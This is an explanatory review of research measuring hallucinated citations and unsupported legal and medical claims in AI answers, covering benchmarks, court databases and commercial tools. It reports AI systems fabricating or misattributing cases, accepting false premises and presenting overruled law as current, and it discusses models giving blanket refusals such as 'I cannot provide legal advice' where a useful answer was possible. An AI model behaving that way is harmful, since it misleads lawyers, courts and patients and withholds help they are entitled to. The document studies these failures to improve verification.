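The reporter citation is enough to look up a case, and the other parts of the citation help show whether it is the right one. A lawyer who attaches the citation to a sentence also claims that the case supports what the sentence asserts.

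### Five kinds of error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort citation errors into five types, based on problems that courts have found in real filings. They constructed the pincite example in the table, and the others come from court records.

| Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A complete list of cases |
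| Case name mismatch | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | The name attached to each number |
| Incorrect pincite | A citation to page 514 of a volume becomes a citation to page 511 | The opinion with its page numbers |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power to police themselves, but the quotation is not in the decision | The full text |
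| Misrepresentation | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the exact defamatory words and who said them, which the decision does not discuss | The full text, and someone able to interpret it |

An existence check catches the first two types if it compares names. If it only tests whether the number leads to a case, the *Tinch* citation passes. Misquotation and misrepresentation require a support check. An incorrect pincite falls between the two checks, since the case is real and may well support the claim, but not on the page given. None of the five types includes a real, accurately quoted case that does not govern the user's situation.

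People make these errors too. While testing their checker on briefs filed before 2022, the researchers found more than ten human errors, including "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". A failed lookup can therefore mean that someone mistyped a digit.

### Eight ChatGPT models

To see whether newer models invent fewer cases, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They based the prompts on real filings that contained hallucinated citations. One was a request to draft a plaintiff's objection after a judge recommended denying the plaintiff a waiver of court fees. The models produced over 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project.

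GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release (mid-2024), then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 (late 2025), still about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate. Comparing GPT-5.1 with the lowest earlier rate overstates the rise somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large (p = 0.001).

These rates count only non-existent cases and mismatched names. A citation passed if the case was real and had the right name, even if the model had misquoted it or cited it for a claim it does not support. The 6.57% is therefore a lower limit on the share of bad citations, and these figures don't show whether the other three types of error became more or less common. The prompts may also have been harder than ordinary legal work because they came from filings in which something had already gone wrong.

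Even when a model hallucinates few of its citations, many of its documents can contain at least one hallucinated citation. If each model wrote one document per prompt, documents averaged about 11 citations. If errors were also independent, about 13% of documents would contain at least one hallucinated citation at a rate of 1.23% per citation, and about 53% would at a rate of 6.57%. The true shares are probably lower because errors tend to cluster.

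Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o release. Lesser-known cases are harder to verify, but citing them doesn't explain the recent rise in hallucinations. The GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases, and one of them had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models.

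### Why court decisions do not give a rate

Evidence on models after GPT-5.1 is indirect and comes mostly from the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. It had 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). But the number of cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools.

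He may be right, but a count of court decisions can't establish it. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. An invented case that nobody notices never enters the database. Each decision also counts once, however many bad citations it involves. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones.

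No one knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so a count of filings with invented cases can't show whether the rate is rising or falling. Suppose courts catch every such filing. If 5% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings contain an invented case in one year and 2% of 40,000 do in the next, the count rises from 500 to 800 even though the rate falls by more than half.

Delays in adding cases to the database may also explain part of the recent decline. Subtracting the four 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Many decisions probably entered it months after the courts issued them, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise.

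eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth during 2025, because in that case people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The argument has some force. But the database depends on a court having noticed the problem at the time, so a more careful search today can't recover the cases that judges missed.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson interpret the court data more pessimistically than Charlotin does, describing hallucinated filings as growing steadily. Their chart shows a running total, which cannot fall, and their paper predates most of the decline Charlotin reports.

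The errors may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If models are inventing fewer cases and making subtler errors about real ones instead, courts will probably notice fewer errors, and the count could fall even if the share of bad citations did not.

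*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64% of its entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases.

### Testing automatic citation checkers

Courts and opposing lawyers do most of this checking by hand. To find out how much of it software could do, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error. The first 1,000 texts are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts by changing a citation, page, quotation or statement of the law.

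The other 300 texts are language models' statements of the main holding of a real case. They come from an earlier dataset whose labels depended on whether a model's two answers about a case agreed. By that test, 115 of the 300 were sound, but when the researchers checked the statements against Westlaw, they could confirm only 42. At least 73 statements were therefore wrong even though the model had been consistent. Methods that check answers without a reference can miss such errors.

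The main system in the test was an agent, a language model that chooses its own next step. It could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion and search its text. It kept a list of what it had confirmed and what was still pending, and it had to stop after 30 steps. The researchers ran five models both in this agent and without tools. They separately tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8 and similar search tools.

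They scored each system on 390 of the texts. Recall is the share of errors that a system found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 in the researchers' agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

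The paper's abstract gives an F1 score of 55.0%, which is GPT-5's score in the agent. Its conclusion gives 68.8% for the best model, which is Claude Code's score. GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms, compared with about one in four of Claude Code's.

False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. If only 6.57% did, and each system kept the same recall and the same number of false alarms per sound citation, roughly 13% of GPT-5's flags and 41% of Claude Code's would be correct. The share of correct flags in a real draft depends on how common all five types of error are, which the ChatGPT experiment did not measure.

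Recall also varied greatly by type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate how well a checker can detect invented citations. The researchers made these citations by combining random numbers with reporters that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A checker can reject such a citation without knowing anything about the case. An invented case with a real reporter and a plausible volume number would be a harder test.

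The test misquotations, by contrast, may be harder to detect than real misquotations. The researchers replaced only one or two words with synonyms, such as changing "falls within" to "resides within", whereas the false quotation from *Chambers v. NASCO* did not appear in the decision at all.

Five of the six systems had their lowest recall on pincites, although the paper concludes that misrepresentation is the hardest type to detect across all systems. Misrepresentation may still be the most serious type, because it changes what the reader believes the law is.

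Checking was also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and half the excerpts had no more than two citations. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of excerpts, which accounted for more than a third of the errors it missed. In about 40% of excerpts it looked up the same citation more than once, often because it found nothing and tried again instead of concluding that the case did not exist. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. At the benchmark's average of about four steps per citation, checking it would take over 4,000 steps, or somewhat fewer if the brief cites the same cases repeatedly.

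### Free and paid databases

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. PACER, the federal courts' official system, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search. CourtListener is free. Its lookup tool matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Hicks, who writes for the organisation that runs CourtListener, stresses that the tool checks only whether a citation exists.

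The briefs behind the benchmark give a rare direct measure of CourtListener's coverage. Its lookup failed to find 2,854 of their 27,949 different citations, or about 10%. Most of the citations it missed were Westlaw numbers or identifiers from Lexis, the other large subscription service. CourtListener may have had some of those opinions but not listed them under these identifiers.

A gap of this size would badly distort the results of a study that used CourtListener alone. By the coverage formula, a study with 90% coverage would measure GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% as about 16%, and the best GPT-4o rate of 1.23% as about 11%. GPT-5.1 would seem to hallucinate one and a half times as often as GPT-4o, when it actually does so more than five times as often. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson avoided this by also checking Westlaw, which most people who represent themselves cannot afford.

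The test texts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Among the automatic checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these citations, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. The weaker models seemed to treat a failed lookup as proof that a case was invented.

When CourtListener had no match, GPT-5 often searched other sources. One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision with only a Westlaw number. CourtListener didn't have it, but a web search found a court document that cited the same case with the same number, and GPT-5 accepted the citation. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations this way. It left another 33 undecided, which was reasonable given the information available to it.

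A mention of a case in another document is weaker evidence that the case exists than it used to be. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases mark hallucinated authorities. The ruling in *Mata* names *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases, so a search for that name returns a genuine court document. A checker has to read the document to learn that it describes the case as fake.

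Missing page numbers cause a separate problem. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In one test, GPT-5 confirmed two quotations from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* but could not check whether they were on the pages cited in the brief, 608–09, because the free copy had no page markers. The corpus lacked this information, so better reading by the model would not have helped.

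How strongly a failed lookup suggests that a case is invented depends on the country. CanLII, a free database, covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. If a recent Canadian case doesn't appear, that is fairly good evidence that a model made it up, whereas in the United States a failed lookup may only mean that the reader needs a subscription.

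### Whether the opinion supports the claim

After finding the right opinion, a checker still has to determine whether it supports the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this step alone with the PARCEL benchmark. They gave seven language models the full text of a decision and one claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain it.

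The claims are written like explanatory parentheticals, the short notes lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that…)". A language model wrote 849 supported claims from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, then altered them to produce the rest of the 3,396 claims. Half of the claims are refuted, and the others are split about equally between supported and not found.

To write a refuted claim, the model changed something the opinion addresses. It might reverse the outcome, swap one party for another, remove a condition, or attribute the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. To write a claim the opinion does not contain, the model added something plausible, such as a sentence length the court never mentioned or a relevant precedent it never cited.

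Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, with the other five models between 90% and 95%. Gemini 3 Flash also extracted the examples on which the claims were modelled, and the paper's description suggests that it wrote the claims too. Its score may be inflated if it found its own wording easier to classify.

All seven models did worse when support was missing than when the opinion contradicted the claim, though for the best model the difference was tiny:

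| Share wrongly marked "supported" | Refuted claims | Claims not in the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven models | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| Average without Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Llama accepted 49% of the claims that were not in the opinion, which accounts for much of the seven-model average. Without Llama, the gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to less than six.

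Contradiction is easier to detect than missing support because a model needs to find only one passage that conflicts with the claim. To establish that support is missing, it has to consider the whole opinion and find nothing that supports the claim. Plausible claims make this harder because they use the right vocabulary and fit what the model already knows about the law.

Demir and Canbaz found signs of this when they examined the 27 claims that at least six models misclassified. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section covers leaving the scene of such an accident, so models often marked the claim as supported.

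PARCEL tests groundedness, so this counts as an error. A lawyer checking a brief might disagree, since the claim is true and the opinion cites the section that makes it true. Some of the wrongly accepted claims may be harmless. But relying on outside knowledge is dangerous when it leads a model to accept an uncited precedent because it seems relevant. This type of claim was the hardest in the benchmark, with an average accuracy of 72%.

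Among the refuted claims, models were least accurate on those that attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse. Their average accuracy was 86%, compared with 97% for altered conditions. A support check that only looks for matching words would miss this error because the words are in the document. A dissent is not the court's ruling, so a lawyer who cites one as the holding has misstated the law.

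Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. However, their figures offer little support for simple voting. At least four models were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, and at least five on 2.21%, so a vote among all seven would be wrong at a rate between those two. Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3%.

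## Checking legal answers against the law in force

An answer can report a real court decision accurately and still be wrong about the law. A later court may have overruled the decision, or it may bind courts only in another state. To catch these errors, a checker has to know what the law is on a particular date, in a particular place and for the person asking.

### Questions about random court cases

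In *Large Legal Fictions*, an early study of legal hallucinations, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked language models mostly about cases rather than about the law itself, which made the answers easier to check. They sampled 5,000 published decisions from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts (where most cases begin), the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They put 14 kinds of question to four models of the time, none of which had a search tool.

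For nine kinds of question, such as who wrote an opinion or when a later decision overruled it, a program compared the answers with existing data. The other five, which included a case's central holding, had no such data, so each model answered twice and GPT-4 judged whether the answers contradicted each other. Because consistent answers can still be wrong, this method gives only a minimum hallucination rate. Even so, GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding of 60 out of 100 Supreme Court cases.

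The March 2024 version of the paper gives hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on the nine checkable kinds of question. A later paper by several of the same researchers cites the upper figure as 82%.

The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases, partly because of how the questions were written. When asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 was always right for Supreme Court decisions, but wrong for 49% of appeals decisions and 83% of district court decisions. Each question included the case's citation. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*, so a citation to that series identifies the court, while a district court citation leaves 94 possible courts.

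The models made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, with prominence measured by how other decisions cite them. They erred least often on cases from 1953 to 1969 and most often on the oldest and newest cases. The newest cases in the sample dated from 2015, so they were probably in the models' training data. Errors on recent cases matter because those cases are the most likely to have changed the law.

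The prompt also had a large effect. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from a district court opinion, its hallucination rate was 0%, but the rate was 100% when they first showed it three sample questions with answers. The model probably declined to quote anything until the samples showed that a quotation was expected, and the researchers counted refusals as non-hallucinations. They describe refusals as generally rare, but refusals may explain the 0% rate on this question.

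Two of the tests came closer to covering current law. In one, the researchers asked when the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 decisions, and GPT-4 gave the wrong year for 73% of them. In the other, they asked when the Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled, and 53% of GPT-4's answers and all of PaLM 2's accepted the false premise. Llama 2's answers almost never accepted a false premise, but often only because they denied that a real case or judge existed.

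### Three commercial research tools

Law firms can buy research tools that search legal databases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. The baseline was GPT-4 without a search tool. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, so the results describe the products as they were at that time.

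Of the 202 questions, 80 were about general legal research, 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 22 had a false premise and 30 were about simple facts of cases. One question asked whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals region, requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't keep only those that the tools got wrong.

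People with legal expertise graded each answer by hand. They first judged whether it was correct and then, if it was, whether its citations supported it. The paper illustrates the grades with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Correctness | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
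| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than most researchers, because they also require the cited source to be the law that governs the question. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024), by Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues at Thomson Reuters, uses the usual meaning, that the answer matches the documents the system retrieved. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the answer reports it faithfully, the answer passes the Thomson Reuters test but fails the one used by Magesh and colleagues.

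The results were as follows. The fifth column divides the hallucinated answers by all answers that were either accurate or hallucinated:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

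GPT-4 hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI and the two Thomson Reuters tools. But when incomplete answers were excluded, the Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. One of them, Ask Practical Law AI, had the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest. If errors were independent and equally common per word in both tools, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's average length. Length could therefore explain about half of the gap between the two tools.

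To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 41 of them, or 85.4%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.77. Its formula is

*κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)*

where *p* is the observed agreement and *q* the agreement expected by chance, here about 37%. Since the graders disagreed on about one answer in seven, and each rate has a sampling margin of roughly five to seven percentage points, small differences between tools mean little. The 16-point gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is harder to dismiss.

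The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and law that did not apply to 38%. In one answer, the tool presented a California precedent on car searches as good law while citing the decision that had overruled it. Westlaw often found relevant documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. It attributed a rule to *Robers v. United States* that the Supreme Court had rejected in that case.

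Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to overruled cases after writing the answer, which would leave the reader without a citation where one is most needed.

False premises caused less trouble than in the earlier study. The tools were most accurate on questions containing them, unlike in the later test of legal RAG systems on the GDPR. Lenient grading may have raised this accuracy, because a refusal on these questions also counted as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

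### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double the Rate of LexisNexis* (2024) describes the criticism that followed. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports a Thomson Reuters spokesperson's statement that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for that. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

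Mike Dahn, who leads Westlaw's product management, responded that internal tests had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). He added that many customers had compared products side by side and chosen Westlaw.

The 90% and 42% accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The 42% does not count incomplete answers as accurate. With those included, 67% of Westlaw's answers contained no hallucination. Some of the remaining gap might be due to the company using easier questions, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote hard ones and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Outsiders cannot tell whether easier questions explain the whole gap without the company's questions and grading rules.

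In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis defends a narrower claim. It promises "not perfection" but that all linked legal citations are free of hallucinations, which amounts to promising that the cited sources exist. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) prefers the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication, and the LexisNexis promise rules out only fabricated citations.

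Some later evidence suggests that lawyers still need to check these tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an October 2026 order in which a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. One case is not enough to estimate the current version's error rate.

### A real rule that does not apply

Courts often see real sources misused. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in mid-October 2026 involved a real authority that did not support what the filing cited it for. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies should measure legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant", meaning that the cited law doesn't justify the model's claim.

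In the main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. But the person has 60 days, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) extends the period when either side is the federal government or one of its agencies, such as the department.

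| Check on the answer "30 days, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" | Opponent was the department | Opponent was a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it about deadlines for civil appeals? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give 30 days? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it govern this appeal? | No | Yes |

A person who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file. The opposite mistake, telling someone who had lost to a private company that they had 60 days, could make them miss the deadline.

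Taranukhin and Shwartz add the context to the usual comparison of claim and source, and write the relation as

*W(c, a, k)*

where *c* is the claim, *a* is the authority and *k* is the context, including the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal status that the answer gives it. In the table, *c* and *a* are the same in both columns, and the verdict changes because *k* does.

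Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can also depend on the date. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be banned from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by such people, so the graders marked the answer as a hallucination. The same answer would have been right after the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024.

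Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways a legal answer can fail. Most of the examples below come from the 2024 commercial tools, but those for jurisdiction and overreach come from their paper.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | Westlaw's tool described a paragraph that is not in the federal bankruptcy rules |
| Attribution | It credited *Robers* with the opposite of what the Court held |
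| Authority status | It gave a three-judge panel's ruling as that of the full appeals court, which had overruled the panel |
| Jurisdiction | A California trial court's order appears as binding law in a housing dispute in British Columbia |
| Date | Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 |
| Stage of the case | Lexis+ AI gave a trial court's standard for awarding legal fees as the standard for changing them on appeal |
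| False premise | Ask Practical Law AI accepted that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case, although she joined the majority |
| Overreach | A model gives 30 days to file a housing claim without knowing where the tenant lives |

One way to score legal answers is to check only claims that could change what a user does, and give riskier claims more weight. Suppose an answer contains nine correct background statements and one wrong deadline. With equal weights, the error rate is 10%. If the deadline counts five times as much as each of the others, the rate is 5/14, or 36%. This avoids FActScore's equal weighting, but someone has to choose the weights.

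A separate grade covers how the model responds when support is missing or incomplete. Depending on the question, the model should answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain. The response "I cannot provide legal advice" contains no unsupported claim, but it fails this grade if the model could have explained the 30-day and 60-day rules.

To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each: a default rule with a real citation, a broad refusal and a carefully limited answer. They extracted 42 pairs of claims and authorities from the 18 answers. According to the labels in the paper's appendix, all 18 answers passed on existence and topic, 13 passed on warrant, and 7 passed on whether the model did what it should have done.

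These figures don't measure how often real systems fail, because no model wrote the answers. The researchers designed five of the six default answers to be wrong despite a real citation, and then labelled them. The pilot does show that the labels can distinguish between errors that a citation check would miss. No one has yet tested whether independent lawyers would apply the labels consistently. A first benchmark of 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

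Magesh and colleagues already caught many of the same errors when grading by hand, since their graders rejected citations to inapplicable law. The main advantage of the proposal is that it would record the reason for the verdict on each claim, so that someone else could check it.

### Questions without an agreed answer

All these methods need a correct answer to compare with. Mik's *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* (2024) argues that many legal questions don't have one, because the law draws on many sources and lawyers often can't say unequivocally what it is. The paper concludes that hallucination on such questions is practically impossible to measure reliably as a departure from the truth.

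Researchers have partly avoided this problem through their choice of questions. Dahl and colleagues left out cases with mixed outcomes and pairs of cases whose relationship was ambiguous. Magesh and colleagues took some of their questions from bar exam preparation material, which has an answer key. Their graders agreed 85% of the time, which is evidence that people can grade legal answers reliably, but that agreement may not hold for more open questions.

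Taranukhin and Shwartz respond by adding a label for unsettled law. A model gets credit if its answer reports that courts disagree, and loses credit if the answer presents one side as settled. The answer can also include an argument for changing the law, provided that it describes the current law accurately and doesn't hide decisions that go the other way. This addresses much of Mik's objection, because lawyers who disagree about the right rule can still agree that the law is unsettled.

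One Lexis+ AI answer stated that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on how an employee must prove causation in a claim of retaliation for taking family or medical leave. The graders marked this as a hallucination because a recent decision of that court had settled the question, and the conflicting rulings were older and came from lower courts. A benchmark that simply rewarded caution would have given the answer credit.

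Lawyers regularly argue in court about whether a decision settles a question, so an "unsettled" label can't remove all disagreement between graders. A study can report the remaining disagreement as a range. If experts agree that 10% of claims are wrong and are split on another 15%, the hallucination rate lies between 10% and 25%.

### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested whether models abstain when none of the available authorities fits. Each question in the CaseHOLD dataset is a passage from a court opinion with the explanatory parenthetical after a citation hidden, and the model must choose the right holding from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

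The test compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", a type that first appeared in September 2026. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These are some of the results:

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
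| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 85.6% | 2.1% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not show some of these differences. On the original questions, which always include the right holding, pplx-decider scored 88.1% and Gemini 88.2%. When none of the holdings was right, pplx-decider chose one much more often than Gemini did. Jev made this mistake least often, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right holdings.

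Demir tested mostly small, cheap language models and had them do little or no reasoning before answering, so stronger models might abstain more reliably. The test also covers only one way authority can be missing. The model has to pick the holding a court attached to a citation, so it can choose correctly even if a later court has overruled the case.

Combining the two types of model reduced errors. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of held-out questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, and otherwise sent the question to a person, the error rate fell to 9.4%. The share of correct results barely changed, but unnecessary reviews, where the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

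Whether this is worthwhile depends on *k*, the cost of a wrong citation divided by the cost of an unnecessary review. The combination is cheaper if

*9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0*

which holds whenever *k* is above about 1.1. Demir found no measured value of *k* for legal research, but a wrong citation that reaches a court can lead to a fine, while an unnecessary review costs a lawyer the time to look up a case.

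## Checking medical answers against guidelines, studies and patient records

Researchers check medical answers against at least three corpora because medicine has no single authority like the law in force, which determines whether a legal answer is right. They use clinical guidelines for a professional body's recommendations, studies for research findings, and a patient's record for what happened to that person.

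A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a woman with a bladder infection. A model recommends nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, at 100 mg twice a day for five days, and cites a trial. The passages in this table are invented:

| Corpus | Relevant passage | Verdict on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Recommends this drug, dose and duration for simple bladder infections | Supported |
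| Cited trial | Tested only a seven-day course | Not addressed |
| Patient's record | Notes a severe allergic reaction to the drug two years ago | Contradicted |

A study that used only guidelines would mark this advice as correct, although it could seriously harm the patient.

### Claims about guidelines

The European Society of Cardiology's guidelines are full of exact numbers, and they grade each recommendation twice, once for its strength and once for the quality of the evidence. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four of these guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five guideline passages. The researchers tried four search methods, three times each, and the verifier marked claims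 as refuted 606 times. They then reviewed all 606 verdicts by hand:

| What the review found | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

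Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the number the verifier actually found. The verifier also flagged many claims more than once. Of the 160 distinct claims it flagged, 59 (37%) were hallucinations.

A doctor confirmed the hallucination labels, but the paper does not describe a similar review of the 235 verifier errors. GPT-5.4, used as a second verifier, also rejected 113 of those 235 claims. If all 113 contradict the guidelines, the share of correct flags rises from 47% to 66%.

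The verifier also missed errors. The doctor reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict, and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included claims that the second verifier disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. That would be more than the 284 errors the verifier caught, although the estimate is rough, with a range of 95 to 963.

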